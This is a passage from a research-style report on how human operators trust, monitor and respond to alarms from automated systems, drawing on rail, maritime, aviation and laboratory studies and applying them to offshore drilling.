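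When software and people differ in which tasks they do well, an operator can't infer from the software's failure at a task people find easy that it will also fail at one they find hard. A program might misread the position of a pipe that anyone could see through the cabin window and still calculate a safe tripping speed far better than any driller. If the two functions share no sensors or calculations, the mistake about the pipe is little evidence that the speed is wrong. The driller also overreacts if he already knows that the error has a harmless and limited cause, or if he counts the visible errors but never learns how often the system prevented an incident.

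Muir and Moray's participants were fairly sensible about how far to extend their distrust. Their distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant. This is harder to judge on a rig where several functions share a screen and may also share data that the driller cannot trace, so he may distrust too many functions or too few.

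### What signallers' trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The pasteurisation experiments mostly test performance, because the researchers make the machine work better or worse and find that trust rises or falls accordingly. On the Norwegian rigs, crews who left systems off because they could not tell how the systems worked lacked process-based grounds for trust. The crew that Sætren studied trusted managers and developers before the technology arrived, which is closer to trust based on purpose.

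In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) examined several of these grounds among people who had used the same automation for years. British rail signallers supervise Automatic Route Setting, software that sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The software does not show which route it is about to set. A signaller who expects a poor decision can set the route before the software does or disable the software on one section of track, and seldom needs to switch it off entirely.

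The researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations for 90 minutes at a time, three of them twice, and noted what they were doing every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring and 9% intervening, though intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with almost the same trains, behaved very differently. They also rated 19 statements about the software, such as "I understand how ARS works".

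The signallers' overall trust was neutral. They agreed that the software performed well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it did when services were disrupted. Most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose to work without it during the researchers' observations. In Lee and Moray's experiments, operators who trusted the automation less than themselves often took full manual control. The signallers could also let the software do the routine work and overrule it where they expected it to go wrong.

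Balfe and colleagues then compared the five signallers who intervened a lot with the eight who intervened little. The low-intervention group was more likely to agree that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more overall and found it less unpredictable. The groups differed on only one statement about reliability and on none about competence. The researchers conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems. Trust was unrelated to how much the signallers monitored, whereas Muir and Moray had found that more trust meant less monitoring.

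These comparisons involve very few people. If the researchers tested all 19 statements for monitoring, intervention and time spent on other things, they made 57 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. They found nine, so some of the differences are probably real, but there is no way to tell which. Signallers in the low group were also more likely to agree that the software gives explicit information on its intended actions, although the researchers say it does not show which route it will set. The researchers did not test whether signallers understood the software, and those who were happy with it may have rated it highly on everything.

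Even if the rail result is right, it need not conflict with the laboratory work. The pasteuriser researchers varied the machine's reliability and gave novices much the same training, so reliability was the main thing that could change trust. On the railway, every signaller used a mature system that rarely broke down, so reliability could hardly explain why some intervened more than others, but their understanding of the system could differ a great deal. Balfe and colleagues suggest something similar, since safety-critical systems are likely to be mechanically reliable and their operators are thoroughly trained. Together, the studies explain what happens to trust when a machine gets worse and why people disagree about the same machine. Both may apply to new drilling software, because its reliability may change between updates and some of the crew may understand it better than others.

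Low intervention can also be a problem. Signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling were more likely to believe the software was right when they were uncertain about a decision. That belief may be justified in normal traffic, but it could become over-trust during disruption, when the signallers themselves thought the software performed poorly.

### Ship's officers and the limits of handing over

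On some Norwegian car ferries, an automatic crossing system follows a set route and adjusts the ship's course and speed. It does not warn of collisions or steer around other vessels, so the officer has to keep a full lookout. Some ferries can also dock automatically. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* presents interviews with 31 seafarers on three such routes, which Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and colleagues carried out during nine days on board. The seafarers trusted the systems highly and sometimes relied on them too much. Their trust had grown gradually as they saw the systems work adequately.

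This supports performance as a ground for trust, but the seafarers judged performance by whether the system did what they would do. A ferry can arrive safely and on time and still fail this test if it sails in a way other professionals would consider poor seamanship. One seafarer worried about passengers wondering what he was doing up there. Operators can quickly judge the system's process by comparing it with their own practice, without knowing how the software works. But the comparison can mislead them if the software uses a better but unfamiliar method, or if it imitates normal practice well until conditions become unusual.

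The interviews also included a case where crews relied on automation in a way its designers had not planned. As the ferry approaches the dock, the system sounds an alarm for the officer to take over. If nobody does, it makes an emergency stop and holds the ferry in position. The safety procedures required the officer to take control after any alarm, but in fog some crews deliberately ignored it so that the ferry would stop and they could study their surroundings before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift towards unsafe practice. The crews understood what the system would do and used it to reduce their workload at a difficult moment. But they were using an emergency function routinely, and they could not judge how often it would fail from the times it had worked.

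Aalberg also analysed a 2023 survey of seafarers on Norwegian ships. The 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in their existing automated systems at 4.08 out of 5 on average. Nearly 7,000 seafarers gave an average rating of only 2.19 when asked whether more automation and self-driving ships would improve safety. The gap between the scores doesn't measure a loss of trust, because the groups and questions differed. Officers were rating equipment they use every day, while the safety question was about a future that few seafarers have experienced. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, Aalberg thinks officers trust their autopilots because they can turn them on and off as they see fit, a choice they might not have on an autonomous ship.

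Bridge officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less. Each additional point on the five-point commitment scale was associated with a 21% lower score for trust in autonomy, after Aalberg controlled for age, experience, type of ship and several other factors. About half the respondents gave the highest score for pride, so the result depends on differences among people who were nearly all proud of their work. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that pride causes distrust. Among the proudest officers, the younger ones trusted autonomy least, and Aalberg suggests they may feel they have more to lose.

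Purpose matters more for autonomous ships than for the pasteuriser, where nobody had reason to ask why the machine existed. Norwegian SciTech News reports that praise for autonomous ships often comes from newcomers to the industry, which can make seafarers unsure of the motives behind the ships. Seafarers also doubted that machines could show seamanship or handle emergencies, which are worries about process and performance. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted 1,009 bridge officers' written answers about autonomy into topics that included over-trust, easy manual takeover, harsh weather and the software's lack of local knowledge. Some officers evidently worried that their colleagues would trust the systems too much.

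One ferry officer accepted that automatic docking might work as well as docking by the crew, but he worried that an officer who had never docked by hand would not have the feel for it when the system failed. In Lee and Moray's terms, an officer without that experience would have low self-confidence, and so would tend to leave the automation on even with good reason to distrust it.

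## Why monitoring lapses under competing tasks

In Muir and Moray's experiments, people who trusted an automatic pump more watched it less, but among British rail signallers trust had no relation to monitoring. Trust can explain only part of why monitoring lapses. Operators also have other work, and it is easy to neglect a system that runs itself when something else needs attention. Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. In the best-known experiments, people missed failures only when they were busy with other tasks, so the word may wrongly suggest laziness.

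### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes one such experiment in detail, with 24 people. The experiment used a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of tasks that resemble parts of a pilot's job. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) write in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that non-pilots can easily understand and perform these tasks.

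Each participant had three tasks on one screen, two of which were always manual. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the second, they switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, although the flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped for a minute. The third task was to watch four gauges for temperature and pressure, but a computer did most of the monitoring.

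The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it in four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it, the program reset the gauge ten seconds after the fault began.

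For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups, and the main difference was whether it changed. The researchers expected constant reliability to produce more complacency, based on Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it.

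The two groups detected the automation's failures about equally well in the first ten minutes. From then on, the group whose automation varied in reliability did significantly better in every ten-minute block. After 40 minutes it detected over 80% of failures, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. The researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

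Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the task by hand, and they responded equally quickly. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group had not neglected these tasks to watch the gauges.

In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had only the gauges to watch. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. This shows that the gauges were easy enough to read and that constant reliability led to complacency only when people also had other tasks to do.

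*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later research and came to the similar conclusion that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also gives attention a central role in automation bias, in which people use a recommendation instead of searching for information themselves.

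Some features of the Navy experiment probably made the effect larger. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But they also told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the computer would handle the gauges, so anyone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. A missed fault did no damage, and the green light was misleading. A driller can face some of the same conditions, for example if managers set targets for the manual work and the automation gives no sign that it has failed. But a missed kick has far worse consequences than a missed gauge fault.

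The automation was also much less reliable than anything a company would put on a rig. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, a range they had not tested. Bailey and Scerbo later studied a highly reliable system and found that monitoring got worse as reliability increased.

### How often an operator should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Because attention is limited, operators can be right to check a reliable system only rarely. To show that operators are complacent, a researcher has to know how often they should have checked as well as how many failures they missed.

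A participant who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds, and always recognises a fault when looking at one, would catch only a third of the faults because each lasts ten seconds. Catching 80% would require a glance every 12.5 seconds for two hours, while also steering the target and pumping fuel. A participant can therefore check the gauges quite often and still miss most of the faults.

The best interval between checks depends on what the checks cost and what they prevent. Suppose that each check costs c, mainly in attention taken from other work, and that the operator checks at regular intervals of length T. The cost of checking per unit of time is then c/T. Failures arrive at a rate r, and each unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed costs d. If a failure is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, it waits T/2 on average before the operator finds it, so delays cost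 rdT/2 per unit of time. The total cost is:

K(T) = c/T + rdT/2

Checking more often reduces the second term but increases the first. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + rd/2 = 0

T = √(2c/(rd))

In an invented example, a driller supervises an automatic function while doing other work, and all losses are measured in minutes of attention. A check takes 12 seconds, so c is 0.2. The function fails once in 50 hours on average, so r is 1/3,000 per minute. Each minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing 12 minutes of attention, so d is 12. The best interval between checks is √(0.4/0.004), or 10 minutes. On this schedule, the average failure goes unnoticed for five minutes, and some for nearly ten. An investigator who looked only at one of the longer delays might call the driller complacent, although he had chosen the schedule with the lowest expected total loss.

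The ideal number of checks rises with the square root of the failure rate, so a system that fails a quarter as often should get half as many checks. The same rule gives a rough test of whether the participants in the Navy experiment used their attention well. Of the two constant systems, the less reliable one left seven faults to the operator every ten minutes, and the more reliable one left two. Operators of the less reliable system therefore faced three and a half times as many failures, and should have checked nearly twice as often and caught a larger share of them, but the two subgroups did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that the participants did not use their attention well, because the subgroups were small and the rule fits imperfectly when a fault disappears after ten seconds.

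The last 20 minutes provide stronger evidence. The automation was off, so the red light no longer came on, and both groups faced the same 16 faults every ten minutes. The best checking interval was therefore the same for everyone, but people who had been using constant automation still missed more faults. They had apparently not adjusted to the change, which is hard to defend as an efficient use of attention.

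The variable group's advantage while the automation was still running is easier to reconcile with Moray and Inagaki's argument. Operators also learn from checking how well the system is currently working, which is more useful when its reliability may have changed. The formula omits this benefit. It may therefore have been sensible to check variable automation more often than constant automation, even though the two failed equally often on average.

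The formula also assumes that the operator knows r, although small errors matter little. If the driller in the example thinks failures are a quarter as common as they are, he will check every 20 minutes instead of every ten, and the total cost will be 25% higher. If he thinks they are a hundredth as common, he will check every 100 minutes, and the total cost will be five times the minimum. A driller who has never seen the function fail may put r close to zero and hardly check at all, which is a danger where companies do not pool their records.

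A larger problem is that the formula counts every minute of delay equally, whereas a kick gets harder to control the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose the driller must notice a failure within four minutes to prevent a disaster. If he checks every ten minutes, he will look too late for 60% of failures. Checking every four minutes would prevent this, assuming he recognises the failure each time, and would raise the formula's total cost only 45% above its minimum. Where a catastrophe is possible, the time available to prevent it should therefore set the longest interval between checks, however reliable the system is.

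Frequent checks may not be enough if they are superficial. A glance can reveal that a pointer has moved, but a slow rise in the mud tank level may look normal at every glance. The driller may have to compare several readings over time, which makes each check take more effort. A display that shows the trend would reduce that effort, so the driller could check more often.

### Overload and boredom

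When an operator is busy, each check takes attention from something more urgent, so c increases. If c quadruples, the best interval between checks doubles, so some reduction in monitoring is reasonable. But difficult well conditions can make the driller busier and also make the automation more likely to fail, which increases r. If r quadruples too, the best interval stays the same. The driller can feel the extra workload but may not know that the risk of failure has risen, and so may check less often than he should.

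Companies often automate to reduce staff, which can give the remaining operators more to watch. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. Designers of small modular reactors plan to use more automation and fewer people. On a semisubmersible rig, automatic pipe tripping has let one operator do the work of two, leaving one fewer person to notice a problem.

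Boredom also causes poor monitoring. If little happens for hours, an operator's attention may wander even without a competing task. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that underload can be as disastrous as overload, because attention slips and operators lose awareness of the situation. Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. This decrement may be partly a form of overload, since watching continuously for a rare event takes effort.

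An overloaded driller needs fewer tasks, or a second person to take some of them, while a bored driller may need more to do. Adding administrative work to a bored driller's screens, however, could recreate the conditions of the three-task experiment. The same driller may need both kinds of help in one shift if a quiet stretch of drilling is followed by several operations to coordinate at once.

The 1993 experiments are better evidence about overload than about boredom. People who only had to watch the gauges did very well, but they worked in 30-minute sessions, and even the more reliable automation in the Navy experiment failed about every five minutes. A driller may go several hours without seeing a failure. Good performance in these sessions therefore doesn't guarantee that a driller with nothing else to do would stay alert through a long shift.

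### What the drilling studies tested

Research on drillers' attention has mostly concerned the well rather than the automation. In *Drillers' Situation Awareness model identifies key cognitive skills*, Roberts describes interviews with 18 experienced drillers, assistant drillers and toolpushers, and many hours watching crews train in a simulator. The drillers tended to call situation awareness "monitoring", but Roberts's model includes more than watching screens. For example, when more mud returns from the well than expected, the driller has to notice the change, understand that it may indicate a kick, and anticipate a blowout if nobody acts.

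In Roberts's model, the driller's mental picture of the well directs where he looks. This could make complacency harder to correct, because a driller who believes the software has everything under control may look less at the readings that would show otherwise. In the model, workload, distractions, stress and expectations can also affect awareness, and colleagues can help interpret a confusing reading or pass on their own mistaken assumptions. Roberts did not test how any of this changes when software takes over part of the work.

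Vital Record's *On alert* describes a study in which Camille Peres and her colleagues measured the awareness of senior-level petroleum engineering students in a drilling simulator. Some scenarios ran normally, and others included a kick or a loss of drilling fluid into the rock. The students rated their awareness lower when something went wrong. They also took longer to respond to failures while drilling than while tripping, though they handled both equally accurately. The researchers thought the delay might reflect differences in how such failures are resolved.

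The awareness scores came from a questionnaire about attention, concentration and task complexity, so they partly reflect how difficult the students found the scenario. Someone who misses a kick might still feel fully aware of the situation. Heart rate did not differ significantly between normal and failure scenarios, which the researchers attributed partly to how short the scenarios were.

Eye tracking avoids some of the problems of self-report. In *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations*, Raza, Kiran and colleagues (2023) recorded where 23 students and one expert with over 30 years of field experience looked during a five-minute drilling scenario. The participants had to interpret the well data on a screen and point out anything abnormal. During the 50 seconds in which a kick developed, the expert concentrated on the gas readings and the volume in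 the mud tanks. The student the researchers chose for comparison kept looking at the drilling speed, which can rise during a kick but also when the bit enters softer rock.

Across the whole scenario, the students spent more time than the expert looking at less important parts of the screen, but there was no clear difference for the areas that could confirm the kick. Raza and colleagues suggest that the expert may have understood the problem quickly and stopped looking, while some students needed longer and others never noticed it. A long look can thus indicate either attention or confusion. The study included only one expert, so the effect of experience can't be separated from that person's habits.

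None of these three studies tested automated control or compared drillers with and without it. Raza and colleagues write that repetitive drilling data induce boredom, but the five-minute eye-tracking scenario was far too short to test that or to show what happens to attention during a long watch. The crew of Transocean Enabler worried about their vigilance during long sessions in the chair, but the auditors did not measure whether it declined.

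The argument that drillers become complacent on automated rigs therefore rests on a comparison with the flight simulation. The jobs have much in common, since both involve manual tasks that compete with a mostly reliable automatic one. It is plausible that drillers miss some failures for the same reason, but the laboratory detection rates cannot be used to estimate how many.

### Short returns to manual control

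Varying the automation's reliability kept people alert in the laboratory, but no company would periodically make a kick detector less reliable to keep drillers attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a more practical remedy in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants again did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engine, this time in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave the engine task back to some participants for ten minutes and then automated it again.

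One group returned to manual control of the task regardless of performance. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups kept the automation throughout. All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that had a manual period detected significantly more failures in the later blocks, when the automation was back on.

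The manual period lasted 10 of the 90 minutes, and researchers measured its effect for about 40 minutes afterwards, so the results do not show how often an operator would need to repeat it during a twelve-hour shift. It is also unclear why the manual period works. Dealing with every fault by hand may remind people what a fault looks like or make them expect more faults. Timing also seems to matter, because participants in the Navy experiment had practised all three tasks by hand before the automation started, and this did not keep the constant group alert.

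Returning a task to manual control could harm performance if people struggle to take it up again. Parasuraman and colleagues tested for this in another experiment in the 1992 report, in which 18 people alternated between ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control and six others worked without automation. They found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control. Automating one task also improved performance on some of the others, although this benefit shrank with practice. But only six people used each version of the automation, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

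The participants in that experiment also had to supervise the automated task and report any deviations after a block. They reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40% of those on the gauges and 25% of those in fuel management. They missed the rest even though the task had been automated for only ten minutes and they had just been doing it themselves.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed a wider range of adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. Adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the system was doing. More limited research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. The review found few detailed guidelines for designing such systems, so a company has to work out for itself when the system should hand a task back.

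That choice is difficult because the remedy for complacency can conflict with the remedy for overload. A system should take tasks away from an overloaded operator, but it may give a task back to one who has missed failures. If he missed them because he was overloaded, the extra task could make his monitoring worse. The 1996 experiment returned the task while participants were already busy, and their monitoring still improved afterwards, but nobody's safety depended on the tracking or fuel tasks in the meantime.

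On a rig, the risk also depends on which task the driller takes back. Manual tripping removes the software's speed limits, and changing mode carries its own risks. Practising kick detection during steady drilling would be safer. The driller could judge the well from the raw readings for ten minutes, while the software kept running and could still raise a warning, and then compare his judgement with the software's. This would be closer to what the 1996 participants did, because they took over monitoring an engine, not controlling it. It would still need a trial in a drilling simulator, ideally one long enough for drillers to get bored.

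Raza and colleagues instead propose using an eye tracker to alert a tired or distracted driller when he stops looking at an important part of the screen. This would take the driller less effort than manual control. However, they have not tested whether the alerts improve kick detection, and their own results show that it is hard to infer awareness from where people look. An expert who looked away after understanding the readings might have one more alarm to deal with.

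## Why operators stop responding to alarms

An alarm should reduce the need for constant checking by alerting the operator when something goes wrong, but this works only if the operator responds. When the danger is rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector are false. People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Why most kick alarms would be false

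Suppose that software decides whether to raise a kick alarm in each of 100,000 equal intervals of drilling. All the numbers in this example are invented. A kick occurs in 0.1% of intervals, the software detects 95% of kicks, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the intervals without a kick. It therefore detects 95 of the 100 kicks and raises 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 intervals. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true.

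Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates:

P(kick | alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the probability of a kick, h is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Because p is very small, false alarms outnumber true ones unless f is also very small.

A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it sounds an alarm, but it will then miss more kicks. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, assuming that its readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not there is a kick.

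| False-alarm rate | Kicks detected out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 intervals | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

Even at the strictest setting, most alarms are false, and the software misses 42 kicks out of 100. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, make the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Designers usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, and accept the false alarms that follow. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach". Better sensors or calculations would help more than a different threshold. To make half the alarms true and still detect 95% of kicks, the software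 would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

The likelihood that an alarm is true also depends on what else the driller has seen. If the mud tanks and pump pressure already suggest a 10% chance of a kick, the same alarm is 68% likely to be true, provided it adds independent evidence. A driller who dismisses it because most earlier alarms were false is relying on an average false-alarm rate that is too high for this situation.

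The software's silence is far more trustworthy than its alarms, which are almost always false. At the original threshold, it stays silent in 94,910 intervals and misses five kicks, or about one in every 19,000 silent intervals.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

An operator decides separately whether to act when an alarm sounds and whether to take precautions while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls acting on the alarm "compliance" and taking no precautions during silence "reliance". This report uses "alarm response" and "reliance on silence" instead, because "compliance" can also mean following rules and "reliance" can also mean leaving a machine in control. A driller responds to a kick alarm by doing a flow check, and relies on silence by turning to other work because no alarm has sounded.

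In principle, operators' response to alarms should depend only on how often alarms are true, and their reliance on silence should depend only on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms would then make a driller slower to act on the next alarm but no more inclined to watch the mud tanks between alarms.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, one of whom they later excluded. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 test trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. In the other two groups, the alarm was right in 48 of the 80 trials. Its 32 errors were all false alarms in one group and all missed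 failures in the other. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge more closely, and their tracking suffered, but they responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with perfect automation. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were still responding to most of them. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge before they responded.

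False alarms also made the students rely less on the alarm's silence. This system never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their tracking was worse than that of the group with perfect automation, even in trials where nothing was wrong and the alarm stayed silent. Overall, they distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than the students who had no alarm.

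Part of this may have been sensible, because the false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student could expect to need the gauge almost every time and might save time by looking early. Dixon and colleagues consider that possibility, but note that these students took longer to decide. They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people conclude that the whole system is bad. The groups had only about eight students each, and the gauge failed far more often than a well kicks.

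Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images and gave them feedback after each answer. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. When green cues became less accurate, the students responded to red ones as before. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, the students stopped relying on green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. Since both cues were equally visible, noticeability alone cannot explain the result. People may fear misses more than false alarms, and so check for themselves at any sign of unreliability.

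The students would have done better by following the cues, even the less accurate ones, so their distrust was a mistake in this task. A driller, though, can often gather better evidence than a two-second look at a blurred picture. Other experiments have found that misses also weaken alarm response somewhat, so the effect may not run in only one direction. There is stronger evidence that false alarms make people rely less on an alarm's silence. On a rig, a kick alarm prone to false alarms would therefore take up some of the driller's attention even when it is quiet.

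### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Most of the others answered either all or none of the alarms.

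Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy if the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, an operator who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, while one who answers them all is right 75% of the time. If the driller in the example matched responses to kick alarms this way, he or she would answer about one alarm in 54 and ignore 98% of the real kicks the software detected. Bliss and colleagues tested no rate nearly that low, and a driller has other evidence besides the alarm, so this only illustrates how badly matching could fail.

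A better rule is to respond when the probability that the alarm is true, multiplied by the loss a response would prevent, exceeds the loss from responding. With 1.9% of alarms true, the prevented loss has to be at least 54 times the loss from responding. If a flow check takes ten minutes, the driller should do one after every alarm as long as an unanswered kick would set the rig back more than about nine hours. A blowout does far more harm than a nine-hour delay. But day to day, the driller sees only lost minutes and false alarms, and on a rig with speed targets, managers see the lost minutes.

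Getty and colleagues gave participants bonuses and penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true, mostly slowly when few were, and with a mix of quick and slow responses in between. These strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties. A slow response can therefore be a correct judgement about incentives, in which case telling operators to take alarms more seriously will do little unless the incentives change too.

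People also find it hard to ignore a useless warning. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. They found the warning especially hard to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging. A driller with a bad alarm may therefore respond too slowly when it is true and still be distracted when it is false.

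### Air-traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The experiments used students doing artificial tasks, where errors lost them a few points. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in real work. They analysed radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts that warned of two aircraft getting too close. False alerts made up 45% of the total, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%.

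Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that false alerts did not appear to cause cry-wolf behaviour in this setting and that the algorithms needed no substantial change.

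*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route airspace or 44% of those nearer airports, and none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. They warned that so many could desensitise controllers, and recommended that reducing them be a priority.

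Wickens and colleagues counted false alerts, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted alerts that were valid by the algorithm's rules but gave the controller no new information, such as an alert about a conflict the controller had just resolved. Better detection would not remove an alert like this, because the software would need information about what the controller has already done or intends to do.

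Neither study rules out a cry-wolf effect in the rare case that matters most. A few hundred alerts are too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in many thousands, and the federal agency commissioned its study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The comparison between centres also rests on few facilities. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on nearly the same data, gives the number as five. False-alert rates can also be much higher than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African upper airspace to be false.

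Field evidence shows that false alarms need not be harmful if operators have a good independent view of the danger. Air traffic controllers, for example, watch the aircraft on radar and use the alert as a backup. In the laboratory, people with a hard-to-read gauge depended on the alarm much more. When conflicts were difficult to visualise, controllers also relied more on the absence of an alert and responded less to the alerts they received. A developing kick is probably more like these conflicts than the easy ones, because a driller has to infer it from several slow changes. Drillers may therefore be more vulnerable to false alarms than the controllers were, but no study has measured this on a rig.

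Studies of drivers are mixed as well. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers responded about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

### Alarm floods and attempts to reduce them

Operators can also fail to respond to alarms they fully trust when there are too many of them. One fault in a plant can push dozens of measurements past their limits, and each may raise a correct alarm. The operator then has to work out which fault set them off. The Ocean Energy Safety Institute's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Offshore Drilling and Production* (2016), a literature review, cites a case in which an unplanned stoppage could set off more than 1,000 alarms a minute. It also links poorly designed alarms to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear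 plant and to the 1994 accident at the Milford Haven refinery, where operators could not work out which alarms mattered.

EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of more than one alarm a minute as very likely to be unacceptable and fewer than one every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable. The American standard ISA 18.2 defines an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. Embergsrud cautions that these thresholds may not suit a driller's cabin.

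Drilling can exceed these limits by a wide margin. Raza and colleagues cite a count of about 26,000 alarms in a week on one rig, most of which the crew could ignore. That is an average of 26 every ten minutes, so an evenly spread week would be one continuous alarm flood, with about 23 seconds for each alarm. Drilling personnel in the pilot study by Roberts and colleagues needed almost that long to respond to one change on the screen. A driller who gave every alarm that much attention would have almost no time to drill. Several people may share the alarms on a rig, and many alarms need only a glance, but nobody could investigate them all. The unacknowledged alarms on Askepott and the missing alarm analysis on Transocean Enabler suggest that companies do not always know how large the alarm load is.

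The usual remedy is rationalisation, in which the company reviews every alarm, removes those that require no action, and ranks the rest by urgency. Some systems do part of this while the plant is running, for example by hiding alarms that are only consequences of another fault.

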